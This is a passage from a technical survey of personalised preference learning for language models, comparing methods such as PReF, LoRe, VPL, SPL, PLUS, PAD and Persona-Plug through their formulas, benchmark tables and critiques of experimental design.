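| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 9 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 93.6 |
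| PersonalLLM, near uniform | 9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | 3.9 on average | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

The PersonalLLM test setup favours LoRe. The dataset contains scores from ten existing reward models, and the team simulated 1,000 known and 1,000 new users by drawing ten random weights for each and adding up the weighted scores. LoRe's central assumption, that a personal reward is a weighted sum, was therefore true by design. Each simulated user also compared only the best and the worst of eight responses.

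The other two datasets contain real people's choices. On the Reddit summaries, with 20 known and 20 new annotators, LoRe scored 2.4 points higher than a single reward. On PRISM, with 643 people in each group, it scored 10 points higher after fewer than four choices per person, which is a surprisingly large gain. PRISM's participants picked their own topics and had no rubric, so their tastes probably differ more than the Reddit annotators', but that may not fully explain the gain.

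Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, dropped the weighted sum but kept a shared structure. Each user has their own reward model, adapted by a LoRA whose matrix $B$ is common to all users and whose other matrix is personal. Users can therefore differ in how the model represents a response as well as in how they weigh its qualities, but this takes far more parameters per user than a weighted sum does. On Reddit summaries with Llama-3 8B, the method correctly predicted 74.65% of choices, against 73.25% for the best earlier method.

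### PReF against VPL and PAL

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the three methods on new users from the Attributes data. The table gives averages over five runs, with 95% margins of error of about 2 points.

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 78 | 56 |
| 10 | 83 | 80 | 59 |
| 20 | 85 | 80 | 61 |

The preprint is inconsistent about what the scores measure. In the text they are AUC-ROC, which measures how well the rewards separate the responses a user prefers from the others, but in the table's caption they are the rate at which personalised responses beat the starting model's. A score of 50 means guessing on the first measure and a tie on the second, so the order of the methods holds either way, but the size of the gaps is hard to interpret.

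VPL did as well as PReF after five answers but stopped improving after ten. Its encoder learned to summarise a set of choices during training and cannot adjust to a new user, whereas PReF's logistic regression keeps refining the weights as answers arrive. Sharing the base rewards was essential in these tests. A reward model trained only on one user's choices needed over 500 to reach its full accuracy.

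Using more base rewards can capture finer differences between people, but it also means estimating more weights for each person. On the PRISM-based data, with 40 answers from each new user, adding base rewards beyond six brought little further gain. Similarly, most of the structure in the table of choices was in its first few dimensions. Since GPT-4o made those choices, the levelling off at six may reflect how GPT-4o simulates people more than how many tastes people have.

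GPT-4 described how the highest-scoring responses differed from the lowest along PReF's main dimensions, producing labels such as "informal versus formal". Users could inspect and correct weights with such labels.

### Picking the best of several responses

A reward can score text but not generate it. The simplest way to use one with a frozen model is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes $N$ responses to the prompt, the personal reward scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This works even with a model available only through an API. However, it requires generating $N$ times as many responses, and it can choose only among responses the model already tends to write. If 5% of a model's responses would suit a user, a set of ten contains at least one suitable response 40% of the time, and a set of 64 does 96% of the time.

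Shenfeld and colleagues used this approach to test PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with science or engineering backgrounds. The published breakdown of results covers 25. Each person saw 30 prompts with two answers and picked one or neither. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons and learned the person's weights from them. The other 15 compared GPT-4o's default answer with a revision of it. GPT-4o had written many revisions, each with a random pair of traits, and PReF picked the one with the highest personal reward.

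The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, counting ties as half, with a 95% interval from 57.4 to 76.6%. If the roughly 400 comparisons were independent, the interval would be about half as wide, so the team seems to have rightly allowed for differences between volunteers. Those differences were large, with some volunteers choosing the personalised answer almost every time and others close to indifferent.

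This is better evidence than most of the field has, because real people both supplied the preferences and judged the results. It is also encouraging that base rewards learned entirely from GPT-4o's role-play were useful to them. But the volunteers compared a first draft with a revision, and a revision that nearly everyone would prefer, such as a more engaging one, could win without any personalisation. To separate the effect of personalisation from that of general improvement, the team would have had to show each person some revisions chosen for somebody else.

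### Steering every token

Guided decoding applies the reward while the model is writing. Since a half-written response has no reward yet, the system needs a value function $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the reward that will eventually follow if the model adds token $a$ to the text so far, $s$. It then shifts the model's probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{LM}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

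Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and the second token's value is higher by 1. The first token is twice as likely as the second under the base model, but after steering with $\beta = 1$, the second is about 1.4 times as likely as the first.

If a user's reward is the weighted sum $\lambda_u^\top \phi$, the value is $\lambda_u^\top \psi$, where $\psi(s,a)$ is the expected total of each base reward from that point on. Developers can therefore train $\psi$ once and switch users by changing $\lambda_u$. However, $\psi$ is defined for a particular way of continuing the text, and a strongly steered model will continue it differently.

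Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, built a system on this principle. Its reward model is a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3-8B, and its token scores come from comparing the copy with the original, as in DPO. At each step, the system takes the base model's ten likeliest tokens and picks the one that maximises

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{LM}}(a \mid s) + \beta\, w_p^\top \log \frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

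The logarithm here stands for a vector of features, and $w_p$ holds the personal weights. In PAD, a small added layer computes these weights from a written preference such as "expert and comprehensive" instead of learning them from choices, so a user has to be able to state what they want.

The obvious alternative to PAD is to put the same description in the prompt. With a single target preference, GPT-4 rated PAD's answers better than the base model's in 84% of cases, compared with 78% for the prompted model's answers. With three preferences at once, the figures were 78% and 76%. On a second set of prompts, PAD led prompting by 5 percentage points for one preference and 9 for three.

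The running costs, measured on one H100 graphics processor, show what each kind of steering takes. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Time, seconds | Memory, GB | Helpfulness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 120 | 17 | 1.06 | −0.92 |
| PAD, top-scoring token | 256 | 34 | 1.34 | 0.82 |
| PAD, random sampling | 358 | 34 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Best of 10 with PAD's reward | 1,250 | 34 | 1.21 | −0.78 |

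Guided decoding doubled or tripled the time, and best-of-10 multiplied it by ten. Memory use doubled because the reward model is as large as the base model. The base model seldom wrote anything funny, so choosing among ten of its answers hardly raised the humour score, while steering each token did. But when the team raised $\beta$ too far, helpfulness and harmlessness fell as the text moved away from what the base model does well.

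PReF also works with guided decoding. Shenfeld and colleagues used a similar value-based method to steer Qwen2.5 7B on the PRISM-based data. An automatic judge preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from a simulated user and 80.2% after ten. The figure was 61.9% with the instructions that PRISM's participants had written for a chatbot in the prompt. However, the simulated users' choices reflected their entire profiles, of which those instructions were only one part.

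### Weighted sums of models

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, moved the weighted sum from the rewards to the language models themselves. The Google researchers first trained $K$ specialised versions of a model, each on one preference, using a separate LoRA for each. For a given user, the score of each possible next token, before conversion to a probability, is

$$\mathrm{logit}_u = \mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{ref}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \big(\mathrm{logit}_k - \mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

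As in DPO, each specialised model implies a reward for any response, so logistic regression on a user's choices again gives their $\lambda$, which can include negative weights. Bose and colleagues had derived a similar mixture in an appendix but tested only rewards.

Such a mixture would be exact for whole responses. If the weights add up to 1, the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is proportional to the product of the specialised policies, each raised to the power of its weight. But a language model rescales its probabilities to add up to 1 at every token, so the mixture is approximate. Chow and colleagues prove an upper limit on the reward this can lose, assuming that any reward is a linear function of the base model's internal features. The limit doesn't shrink to zero even with a complete set of specialised models.

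They compared each user's mixture with a model trained by RLHF for that user alone, as a practical upper limit. Averaged over five new users per task, the mixtures reached 83% of that model's performance on UltraFeedback, 88% on writing prompts for an image generator and 72% on sleep coaching. The mixtures also beat merged models in the style of *Personalized Soups* and two versions of PAD. Reward models or Gemini 1.5 Flash simulated all 15 users, and the sleep-coaching users had profiles based on real people's sleep records.

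Performance dropped sharply with fewer than 7 specialised models on UltraFeedback, 5 on image prompts and 13 on sleep coaching. The number needed seems to depend on how varied the preferences are, so PReF's six may not apply generally. Using more models also takes more computation, because mixing outputs exactly requires a pass through every specialised model for each token. The full set of 30 for UltraFeedback would require 31 passes per token, counting the reference model. A variant that needs less computation accepts or rejects tokens proposed by the reference model, but it slows down when the user's preferences are far from that model's typical output.

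### A small ranker without personal weights

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied what limits best-of-N. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a user's profile and had it write 64 responses to each prompt, on nine datasets that included the user's own text for comparison. They measured quality by ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with that text. An oracle that always picked the response with the highest overlap kept improving up to 64 candidates. The best of four general reward models, each with about 8 billion weights, achieved at most 23% of the possible gain, and on long answers it did no better than picking a response at random.

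Their replacement is a factorised ranking model, which separates understanding the text from scoring it. The language model has already processed the request, the profile and the response, so a small network takes its internal state for each and returns a score. The default version has 2.8 million weights, all shared between users. It was trained on the language model's own candidate responses, labelled by their overlap with what the user wrote. It beat the general reward models on all nine datasets, and a 30-million-weight version captured between 12 and 66% of the possible gain. An 8-billion-weight reward model that the team fine-tuned for each dataset did better, capturing 22 to 70%.

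The ranker's appeal is its speed. On one graphics processor, writing 64 short candidates took 0.65 seconds. Scoring them took another 2.38 seconds with a general reward model and 0.0001 seconds with the ranker. In practice, the team's software had to recompute the internal states, which raised the ranker's time to 0.13 seconds, still 18 times faster than the reward model. For long answers, writing the candidates took about 11 seconds, so faster scoring saves only a small part of the total time. The ranker can also steer a single response by intervening where the model is unsure of the next token. On seven of the nine datasets, the result fell between that of a single random response and that of the ranker's pick from four.

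Ma and colleagues also compared the ranker with PReF, LoRe, VPL and PAL on explanations of why a product or place would suit a user. Each of the four learned a user's vector from up to eight past interactions. VPL matched the ranker and scored higher than PReF, LoRe and PAL on all three datasets. On the Amazon data, VPL scored 0.263, PReF and PAL 0.260, and LoRe 0.250. PReF's and LoRe's own developers had reported the reverse order.

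The most telling check was to give each user somebody else's vector. The average score changed by at most 0.0008 for every method, so the vectors contributed almost nothing personal. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the profile in the prompt, which meant that the candidates were already written for the right person and only had to be judged on which read most like a real review. Such vectors could still be useful where the prompt contains no profile. These vectors were also fitted to choices based on word overlap rather than made by people, and those choices may have carried little information about anyone's taste.

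## Whether one vector can hold a person's preferences, 2025 to 2026

Exchanging users' vectors hardly mattered in Ma and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the prompt also contained the user's profile. But it would also hardly matter if the vectors carried no information about the users. Kim and Kim reported this kind of failure in VPL in March 2026. After training on choices from four types of user, VPL's encoder returned practically the same vector for everybody, and its reward model predicted choices no better than a model with no information about the user.

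Some researchers have responded by repairing the encoder. Others have replaced the vector with a written summary of the user.

### Why a reward model can ignore the user vector

The failure is posterior collapse, which Latent DPO also had to guard against. A reward model can often predict choices without $z$ because it receives the whole prompt and response, and many choices depend on qualities that nearly everyone likes. Kim and Kim also blame the encoder's task, which is difficult because choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress. The encoder's output is therefore unstable early in training, and the reward model learns to ignore it.

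The Bradley-Terry formula may add to the problem. VPL joins $z$ to the vector $e$ of a response and feeds both to a small network. If that network were linear, with $r = a^\top e + b^\top z$, the gap between two responses for the same user would be

$$r_1 - r_2 = a^\top(e_1 - e_2),$$

and $z$ would cancel. The user vector can affect a prediction only by changing how some feature of the response counts, for instance by making length count against a response for Ana and in its favour for Ben. VPL's network isn't linear, so it can learn to do this, but shared preferences are easier to learn. Until the network makes use of $z$, differences between users' vectors bring no gain, and the KL term penalises them. In a collapsed run that Kim and Kim traced, the encoder's means and log-variances carried some signal at first and then settled near zero, which makes every user's distribution the same as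 the prior.

A heavier KL penalty should make collapse more likely, but the penalty can't be the whole explanation. If every mean in a vector of 1,024 numbers were 1 and every spread were 1, the KL divergence would be 512. At the lowest weight that Kim and Kim tried, $3 \times 10^{-7}$, this adds 0.00015 to a loss of roughly 0.65. With two types of user, VPL collapsed on both base models at that weight but did not collapse at a weight ten times higher. Lowering the weight is therefore an unreliable first remedy.

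### Three checks for collapse

One check is to count the active units in $z$. A unit is active if the variance of its mean across users is above a small threshold, here 0.005. If no unit is active, the encoder gives nearly the same mean for every user.

A high count of active units doesn't show that the vector is useful, though. With two types of user and the middle KL weight, about 90% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy was within 0.2 points of a user-blind model's. The encoder was responding to something in the choices that didn't help predict new ones.

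The swap test exchanges the chosen and rejected responses in every pair of a user's choices, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite taste. If the encoder has learned anything about preferences, the two users should get different vectors. Kim and Kim ran this test on Pets, the simple dataset of choices between animals. With Llama-3.2-3B as the base model, swapping the choices reversed the sign of the mean, $\mu_{\mathrm{swap}} \approx -\mu$, and left the spread almost unchanged. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, neither the mean nor the spread changed.

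The third check replaces the user's $z$ with random noise from the prior and measures how much worse the reward model's predictions become. In the collapsed runs, the difference was negligible.

The results of these checks aren't always consistent with accuracy. VPL scored 75% on Pets with the 8B model, well below its 99.7% with the 3B model. That was still above the 61% of a user-blind model, a lead VPL should not have had if its reward model ignored users completely.

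### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), uses the result of the swap test as a training objective. It makes mathematical sense for reversed choices to give a mirror-image vector. In PReF, where a user's reward is a weighted sum, reversing every choice changes the sign of each difference $d_s$ in the logistic regression, so the best-fitting weights change from $\lambda$ to exactly $-\lambda$. The matrix that records how much the answers have revealed stays the same, because reversed answers are just as informative. VPL's encoder has to learn this symmetry, which PReF has automatically.

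SPL makes three changes to VPL. The first is an extra loss that pushes the encoder towards the mirror image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\mathrm{swap}})\big) + \eta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\mathrm{swap}})\big), \qquad \ell = \log \sigma^2.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and $-1$ for opposite ones. The first term is therefore largest when the encoder returns the same mean for both users, and zero when it returns opposite means. The second term, with a weight $\eta$ of 0.1, keeps the spreads similar. Because a cosine ignores length, two tiny vectors can minimise this loss and still have no noticeable effect on the reward.

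The second change gives the encoder's distribution a more flexible shape. A few choices may fit two quite different types of user, and a single bell curve can describe that only by covering everything in between. SPL passes a draw from the bell curve through a normalizing flow, a series of reversible transformations that can bend the distribution into other shapes. Each step shifts and rescales the numbers:

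$$z_k = m_k(z_{k-1}, c_d) + s_k(z_{k-1}, c_s) \odot z_{k-1},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The networks $m_k$ and $s_k$ also receive information from the encoder, and the swap determines what each of them gets. If the encoder outputs an extra vector $c$ for the real user and $c_{\mathrm{swap}}$ for the reversed one, then

$$c_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - c_{\mathrm{swap}}), \qquad c_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + c_{\mathrm{swap}}).$$

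For example, if $c = (3, 1)$ and $c_{\mathrm{swap}} = (-1, 1)$, then $c_d = (2, 0)$ and $c_s = (1, 1)$. The shift is controlled by $c_d$, the part that reverses with the user's choices, while $c_s$, the part that stays the same, such as the subject of the questions, controls only the scale. This helps preserve the mirror image through the flow.

The third change in SPL is that the reward model uses $z$ to compute a scale $\gamma(z)$ and a shift $\delta(z)$, and changes the response's vector $e$ into $\gamma(z) \odot e + \delta(z)$, instead of placing $z$ next to $e$. Even in a linear reward model, $z$ would no longer cancel, because $\gamma(z)$ multiplies the difference between the two responses' vectors. The scale can be positive on length for Ben and negative for Ana. If $z$ carries little information, the model can leave $e$ almost unchanged.

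### How much the repair helped

The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly at the middle KL weight, with the share of active units in brackets.

| User types | Base model | User-blind | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Llama-3.2-3B | 62.3 | 62.4 (88) | 63.3 (93) |
| Two | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 62.7 (91) | 63.7 (97) |
| Four | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.1 | 57.0 (0) | 61.6 (82) |
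| Four | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4 | 57.1 (0) | 62.2 (96) |

With four types, VPL had no active units at any of the three KL weights and scored about 57%, while SPL scored between 61.5 and 62.5%. With two types, SPL's gain over VPL was about one point or less. SPL needed less than 2% more training time.

Kim and Kim tested the three changes separately and in combination on four types with the larger base model. The flow alone raised accuracy to 59.1%, and adding either of the other changes raised it to about 62.1%. The mirror loss and the new conditioning had no effect without the flow, even together. So the way $z$ enters the reward model cannot explain most of the failure. The mirror loss mattered more on the smaller model, where removing it cut accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

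SPL's advantage shrinks when the encoder sees fewer choices from each user. The main tests gave it up to eight. With two to four, SPL scored 58.1% on four user types, only 1.2 points above a model that doesn't distinguish between users. The choices also came from a pool of 16 questions, as in VPL's tests with Llama-2, so the encoder could still have memorised which answers go with which user type.

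### Why VPL's scores changed

VPL originally scored about 75% on two types of user, while a single reward model scored 50%. Here both scored 62%. A model that isn't told which user it is predicting cannot reach 62% if the two types make opposite choices on every pair, so the types must agree on many of these pairs.

The dataset sizes also suggest that Kim and Kim didn't remove the pairs on which all the users agreed. Their appendix lists 61,678 samples for two types and 123,356 for four, which is 30,839 per type in both cases. VPL's developers did remove those pairs, which left about 4,000 pairs for two types and about 7,500 per user for four. Repeated training examples could explain some of the difference in size, but a filter based on disagreement would be unlikely to leave exactly the same number per type in both datasets, and the appendix doesn't mention one.

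Pairs on which both types of user agree make personalisation look less useful and also make it harder to learn. If the two types disagreed on one pair in ten, a 25-point lead on the disputed pairs would raise overall accuracy by only 2.5 points. With eight randomly chosen pairs per user, the encoder would receive no disputed pair for $0.9^8 = 43\%$ of users, so it could not identify their type. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but real chatbot users presumably agree on many comparisons too. VPL's original result is therefore compatible with Kim and Kim's, and the later test is probably closer to ordinary use.

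### Keeping choices on users' devices

Collapse is a greater risk when each person's data stays separate. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, adapted VPL to federated learning, in which each user's device trains on its own data and a server averages the resulting model updates. Each device has few choices to learn from and may have no examples of preferences that differ from its user's. The KL term can then outweigh the evidence from those choices and pull every vector to the centre.

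Their system, FedVPA-GP, replaces the fixed prior with a mixture of other clients' distributions:

$$p_i(z) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2).$$

In the 60/40 example from the introduction to variational autoencoders, a user with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ paid a KL penalty of 2.3 under the standard prior. If the prior is instead an equal mixture of two other clients' distributions, one identical to the user's and one centred at $-2$, the penalty falls to 0.69. If the user's client learns to put all the weight on the matching client, the penalty disappears. The system learns these weights with the Gumbel-softmax in its name, which adds random noise to the client's score for each peer and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. This approximates choosing a peer at random while still allowing training by gradient descent.

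A second addition pulls each client's vector towards one of several prototypes and keeps the prototypes at right angles to each other. The server groups clients by their average vectors to decide which prototype each client gets. Koo and colleagues used two prototypes for a population with two groups, so the clean separation in their plots of the vectors comes partly from the method's design.

Half of the simulated clients had data that favoured the more helpful response, and half had data that favoured the less harmful one, all from the Anthropic data that DPL also used. With Gemma-2B and 100 clients, the model trained with FedVPA-GP beat the original model in 60% of comparisons on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness, compared with 53% and 80% for a plain federated VPL. In a smaller experiment on clients absent from training, FedVPA-GP scored 63% and 91%, and federated VPL scored 49% and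 75%. A GPT model judged up to 30 samples per evaluation. A 60% win rate on one set of 30 has a margin of error of about 18 points.

It is also unclear how FedVPA-GP's formula for combining the vector with the reward model's scores would teach the model that one client prefers helpful responses and another harmless ones. The reward model is a selector that takes two responses, A and B, and scores each option. FedVPA-GP adds $f(z)$ to these scores, and $f$ does not depend on what the responses contain. For a client with a fixed vector, this can only favour whichever response is in position A, or whichever is in position B. During training, the encoder computes $z$ from the same labelled pair that the selector then has to score, so $z$ can encode which response was preferred.

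The raw choices stay on the device, but each client sends the mean and variance of its vector to the server, which passes them on to other clients. These statistics take up only 256 bytes per round, but they are meant to describe the person's preferences, so some personal information still leaves the device.

### Learning without knowing who chose what

VPL requires data showing which choices came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. They worked on simulated driving and robot control, so their results are only indirect evidence about language models.

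Their method, P3L, turns each recorded sequence of movements into a vector and subtracts the rejected one from the chosen one in every comparison. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, then extracts a few directions $w_i$ from these differences. P3L keeps the opposite of each direction as well, since some people will want the reverse. None of this requires names. A new user answers some comparisons, and each direction receives a weight

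$$k_i \propto \exp\Big(\text{average of } \log \sigma\big(w_i^\top d\big)\Big),$$

where $d$ is the chosen vector minus the rejected one. A direction thus counts in proportion to the typical probability it gives to the user's answers. Because the formula uses an average and not a sum, more answers make the weights more reliable but do not concentrate them on the best direction.

In a task where a robot arm had to reach one of four goals, anonymous P3L predicted 93.5% of new users' choices, compared with 52% for VPL and 55% for a single reward. In a simulated kitchen with four tasks, the figures were 72%, 52% and 55%. These users gave 60 answers in the robot arm task and 180 in the kitchen, far more than one could ask of a chatbot user. Good predictions also did not guarantee good behaviour. In the kitchen, policies trained on anonymous P3L's rewards completed the user's preferred task only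 5% of the time, compared with 10% for VPL and 66% for a version of P3L that knew who had made each choice.

Kalra and colleagues, citing Kim and Kim, report that VPL suffered posterior collapse in two of their environments. They describe a numerical failure in which the encoder's means became "not a number" and training stopped working, which is different from an encoder that runs normally but returns the same vector for everyone. Elsewhere in the study, VPL failed to beat a single reward, which is better evidence that its vectors weren't helping. They also object that VPL accepts only a fixed number of answers, but this applies only to the version for control tasks. The language version uses self-attention to combine any number of pairs.

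### Describing the user in words

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on VPL, suspected that a fixed-length vector loses too much of the information in a person's choices and conversations. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they presented PLUS, a method in which a language model writes a short summary of the user and a reward model takes that summary as input along with each response.

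A language model without special training tends to summarise the wrong things. From choices that showed a preference for cats over dogs, one untrained summary concluded that the user liked short, factual information. PLUS therefore trains the summariser by reinforcement learning. The reward for a summary $s$ is the log-probability that it leads the reward model to assign to a choice the user really made:

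$$R(s) = \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, s) - r(x, y_l, s)\big).$$

If the reward model assigns that choice a 60% probability when given one summary and 75% when given another, the summaries receive rewards of $-0.51$ and $-0.29$, and training makes summaries like the second more likely. The reward model then trains on the new summaries, and the two steps alternate.

The table shows the percentage of choices that a small reward model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, predicted correctly when given different information about the user. In the third column, the training users preferred cats or dogs, and the test users chose between birds and rabbits. The last column uses real people's choices from PRISM, with five conversations from each person as evidence and a sixth as the test.

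| Information about the user | Two types | Four types | New pets | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| VPL's vector | 58.4 | 54.2 | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| Past choices as text | 59.6 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 60.1 |
| Summary, untrained writer | 59.9 | 56.9 | 85.8 | – |
| Summary, PLUS | 69.4 | 62.1 | 93.7 | 62.9 |
| True type, stated in words | 69.1 | 70.6 | 100 | – |

With two user types, PLUS did as well as a model that was told the user's type. With four, it achieved half of the possible gain, and only 37% with larger models. Putting the user's choices into the reward model's prompt, a comparison missing from the original VPL tests, helped much less. Training the summariser also helped more than using a stronger one. With two types, a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored 59.3% when GPT-4o wrote the summaries and 69.9% when trained together with a 3-billion-parameter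 summariser. With four types, the difference was under 2 points.

The results on new pets show an advantage of language over vectors. A reward model can understand "this user prefers rabbits" without new training, whereas a vector that means "cats, not dogs" gives it no guidance about rabbits. Even untrained summaries scored 86%, and the margins of error are wide enough that the further gain from training is uncertain.

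### Is the vector too small?

Nam and colleagues attribute VPL's poor scores to compression. But identifying one of four types takes only two bits, far less than VPL's vector of at least 512 numbers can hold. SPL's result also counts against the explanation, since SPL uses a vector of 1,024 numbers and scored about 62% on four types, much the same as PLUS. The two papers use datasets built in different ways, and nobody has run the methods side by side, so the similar scores don't show that SPL and PLUS are equally good. But the evidence suggests that VPL's weakness lies in how its encoder learns.

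PLUS also has a far more capable encoder. Its summariser is a 3-billion-parameter language model trained for the task, while VPL's encoder is a small network on top of frozen representations. Some of the improvement may come from that extra capacity and would remain if the same language model produced a vector instead of a summary. A fair test would give both methods the same encoder and change only the form of its output.

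Results from real users don't clearly favour either side. On PRISM, PLUS scored 2.5 points higher than VPL for users in the training data, but all the personalised reward models did poorly on new users. LoRe had earlier gained ten points over a single reward on new PRISM users, but it started from a much stronger pretrained reward model.

### Summaries and closed models

Companies that sell access to a language model usually accept text but not vectors, so a written summary of a user can go into the prompt where a vector usually cannot. Nam and colleagues gave summaries of 308 PRISM users who were not in the training data to GPT-4o and had it answer two prompts for each user. These answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 72% of the time, as judged by a reward model trained on preferences that users had stated in a survey. The figure with GPT-4.1 was 69%. Users did not judge the answers themselves.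 The test also did not include answers based on a different user's summary, which would have helped to separate personalisation from general improvement.

*SynthesizeMe* builds its descriptions without training a summariser. A language model proposes explanations for a person's past choices, checks them against other choices by the same person, and condenses the successful ones into a persona. The prompt then contains this persona and a few informative past choices. Combining these prompts with a fine-tuned reward model gave the best overall results on data from 854 real users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. This combination outperformed methods including VPL and PAL.

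POPI, which appeared in 2025 and was revised in 2026, is closer to PLUS. Like PLUS, it uses reinforcement learning to train a model that summarises a user's preferences, but it trains that model together with the one that writes the answers, whereas PLUS trains it together with a reward model. POPI's summaries also improved the answers of other language models whose weights stayed fixed. This is convenient, and it also bears on whether people can understand the summaries. Two models trained together could develop a private code, in which an ordinary phrase stands for something else. If a summary also helps a model that was never trained with the summariser, the improvement probably comes largely from the summary's ordinary meaning.

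### What each form costs

Users can read a summary of what a system has learned about them, correct a mistake or delete a sentence, and the model will receive the edited version. This answers one of the objections Gârbacea had to deal with, that users can't inspect this information. They still can't be sure that the model will interpret every phrase as they do. A leaked summary also reveals more than a leaked vector, although a vector offers little protection against anyone who has the model that uses it.

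A text summary takes little storage. At 100 tokens it occupies about 500 bytes, less than the 2 KB needed for 1,024 numbers at two bytes each, though far more than LINEUP's 16 bytes. It needs much more memory during use. At the cache size reported for Llama-3-70B, 100 tokens occupy 33 MB throughout a conversation, ten times as much as a prefix of ten entries. The raw evidence would need far more, over 1 GB for eight pairs of 200-token responses. The summariser also has to run again whenever a user's preferences change, and writing 100 tokens takes longer than computing a vector in one pass.

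Vectors make it easier to adjust a preference by degrees. In PReF, an operator can halve a user's weight on formality and change every predicted reward by a known amount, whereas with a request for "slightly less formal" answers, the model determines the size of the change. A vector can also come with a measure of uncertainty, which PReF uses to choose its next question, while a summary may be worded just as confidently after two choices as after two hundred. These advantages depend on the vector having a stable meaning, and the collapsed encoders show that this isn't guaranteed.

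A system can also use both text and a vector, as Profile-to-PEFT does when it turns a written summary of the user into a vector. Users could edit the summary, and the model would not have to keep it in its prompt.

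## Ways of connecting a user vector to the model, 2025 to 2026

Developers can connect a user vector to the base model by placing it in front of the request like an extra word, adding it to the numbers that pass between the model's layers, or using it to change the model's weights. Latent DPO's adapter, which fills entries in the key-value cache, is close to the first option, and User-LLM's cross-attention is close to the second. The choice affects how much the vector can change the model's behaviour, what the operator has to store for each person, and how much access to the model developers need.

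### A vector as an extra word

Jiongnan Liu and colleagues introduced Persona-Plug in 2024 and presented it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025. According to the description in *CARD* (2026), an encoder turns each item in a user's history into a vector $h_i$, and the system combines these into one vector that depends on the current request $x$:

$$P_u(x) = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(\sum_i w_i(x)\, h_i\Big), \qquad \sum_i w_i(x) = 1.$$

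If someone has reviewed both cookery books and thrillers, a request about a thriller can give the thriller reviews more weight. The projection is a small network that converts the average into the format of the base model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input. The result is placed before the request, along with a trained instruction vector shared by all users. Training adjusts the projection, the instruction vector and the request encoder so that the frozen base model predicts what users wrote. Adding a new user requires no further training.

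*ComMer* (2025) criticises this design because the average changes with every request, so an operator cannot compute it in advance and has to store a vector for every past item. For a person with 50 past items, at 768 numbers per vector, that is 38,400 numbers. But the extra computation is negligible. In Chen and colleagues' comparison with LatentPersonal, Persona-Plug took 0.0014 seconds to process eight past interactions.

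*Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that Persona-Plug improves significantly on retrieval, which pastes relevant past items into the prompt. In *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that its advantage varied by task. On LaMP, Persona-Plug identified the paper an author would cite in 56% of cases, against 44% for retrieval, and nearly halved the error in predicting product ratings. When the model had to write headlines, paper titles or tweets, the two methods were within one point of each other on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's own text. The model scored 52% on citations without personalisation, better than with retrieval, so some of Persona-Plug's lead there may come from having been trained on the task.

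### Personal vectors and style instructions

People often tell a chatbot how to write, and a request for a warm or critical tone can override what the model has learned about the user. To deal with this, Song and colleagues extended Persona-Plug into PsPLUG, which puts three vectors in front of the request: one shared by all users, one computed from a written profile of the user, and one computed from the request.

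For training, the base model writes a response $y^s$ that follows a style instruction $s$ without any information about the user. The system then applies the DPO loss, with the user's own text $y^u$ as the preferred response and $y^s$ as the rejected one. Both responses are paired with the same prompt and style, so the vectors should learn how the user differs from the base model's usual way of following the instruction. But because a person wrote $y^u$ and a model wrote $y^s$, training may also pick up general differences between human and model writing, though the shared vector can absorb some of them. The user also wrote $y^u$ without seeing the style instruction, so in some pairs the preferred text won't follow it.

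An operator can multiply the user's vector by a number $\alpha$ while the model runs. A value of 0 removes the personal signal, and a value above 1 strengthens it. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't alter the other two vectors, so the model should interpret the request in largely the same way.

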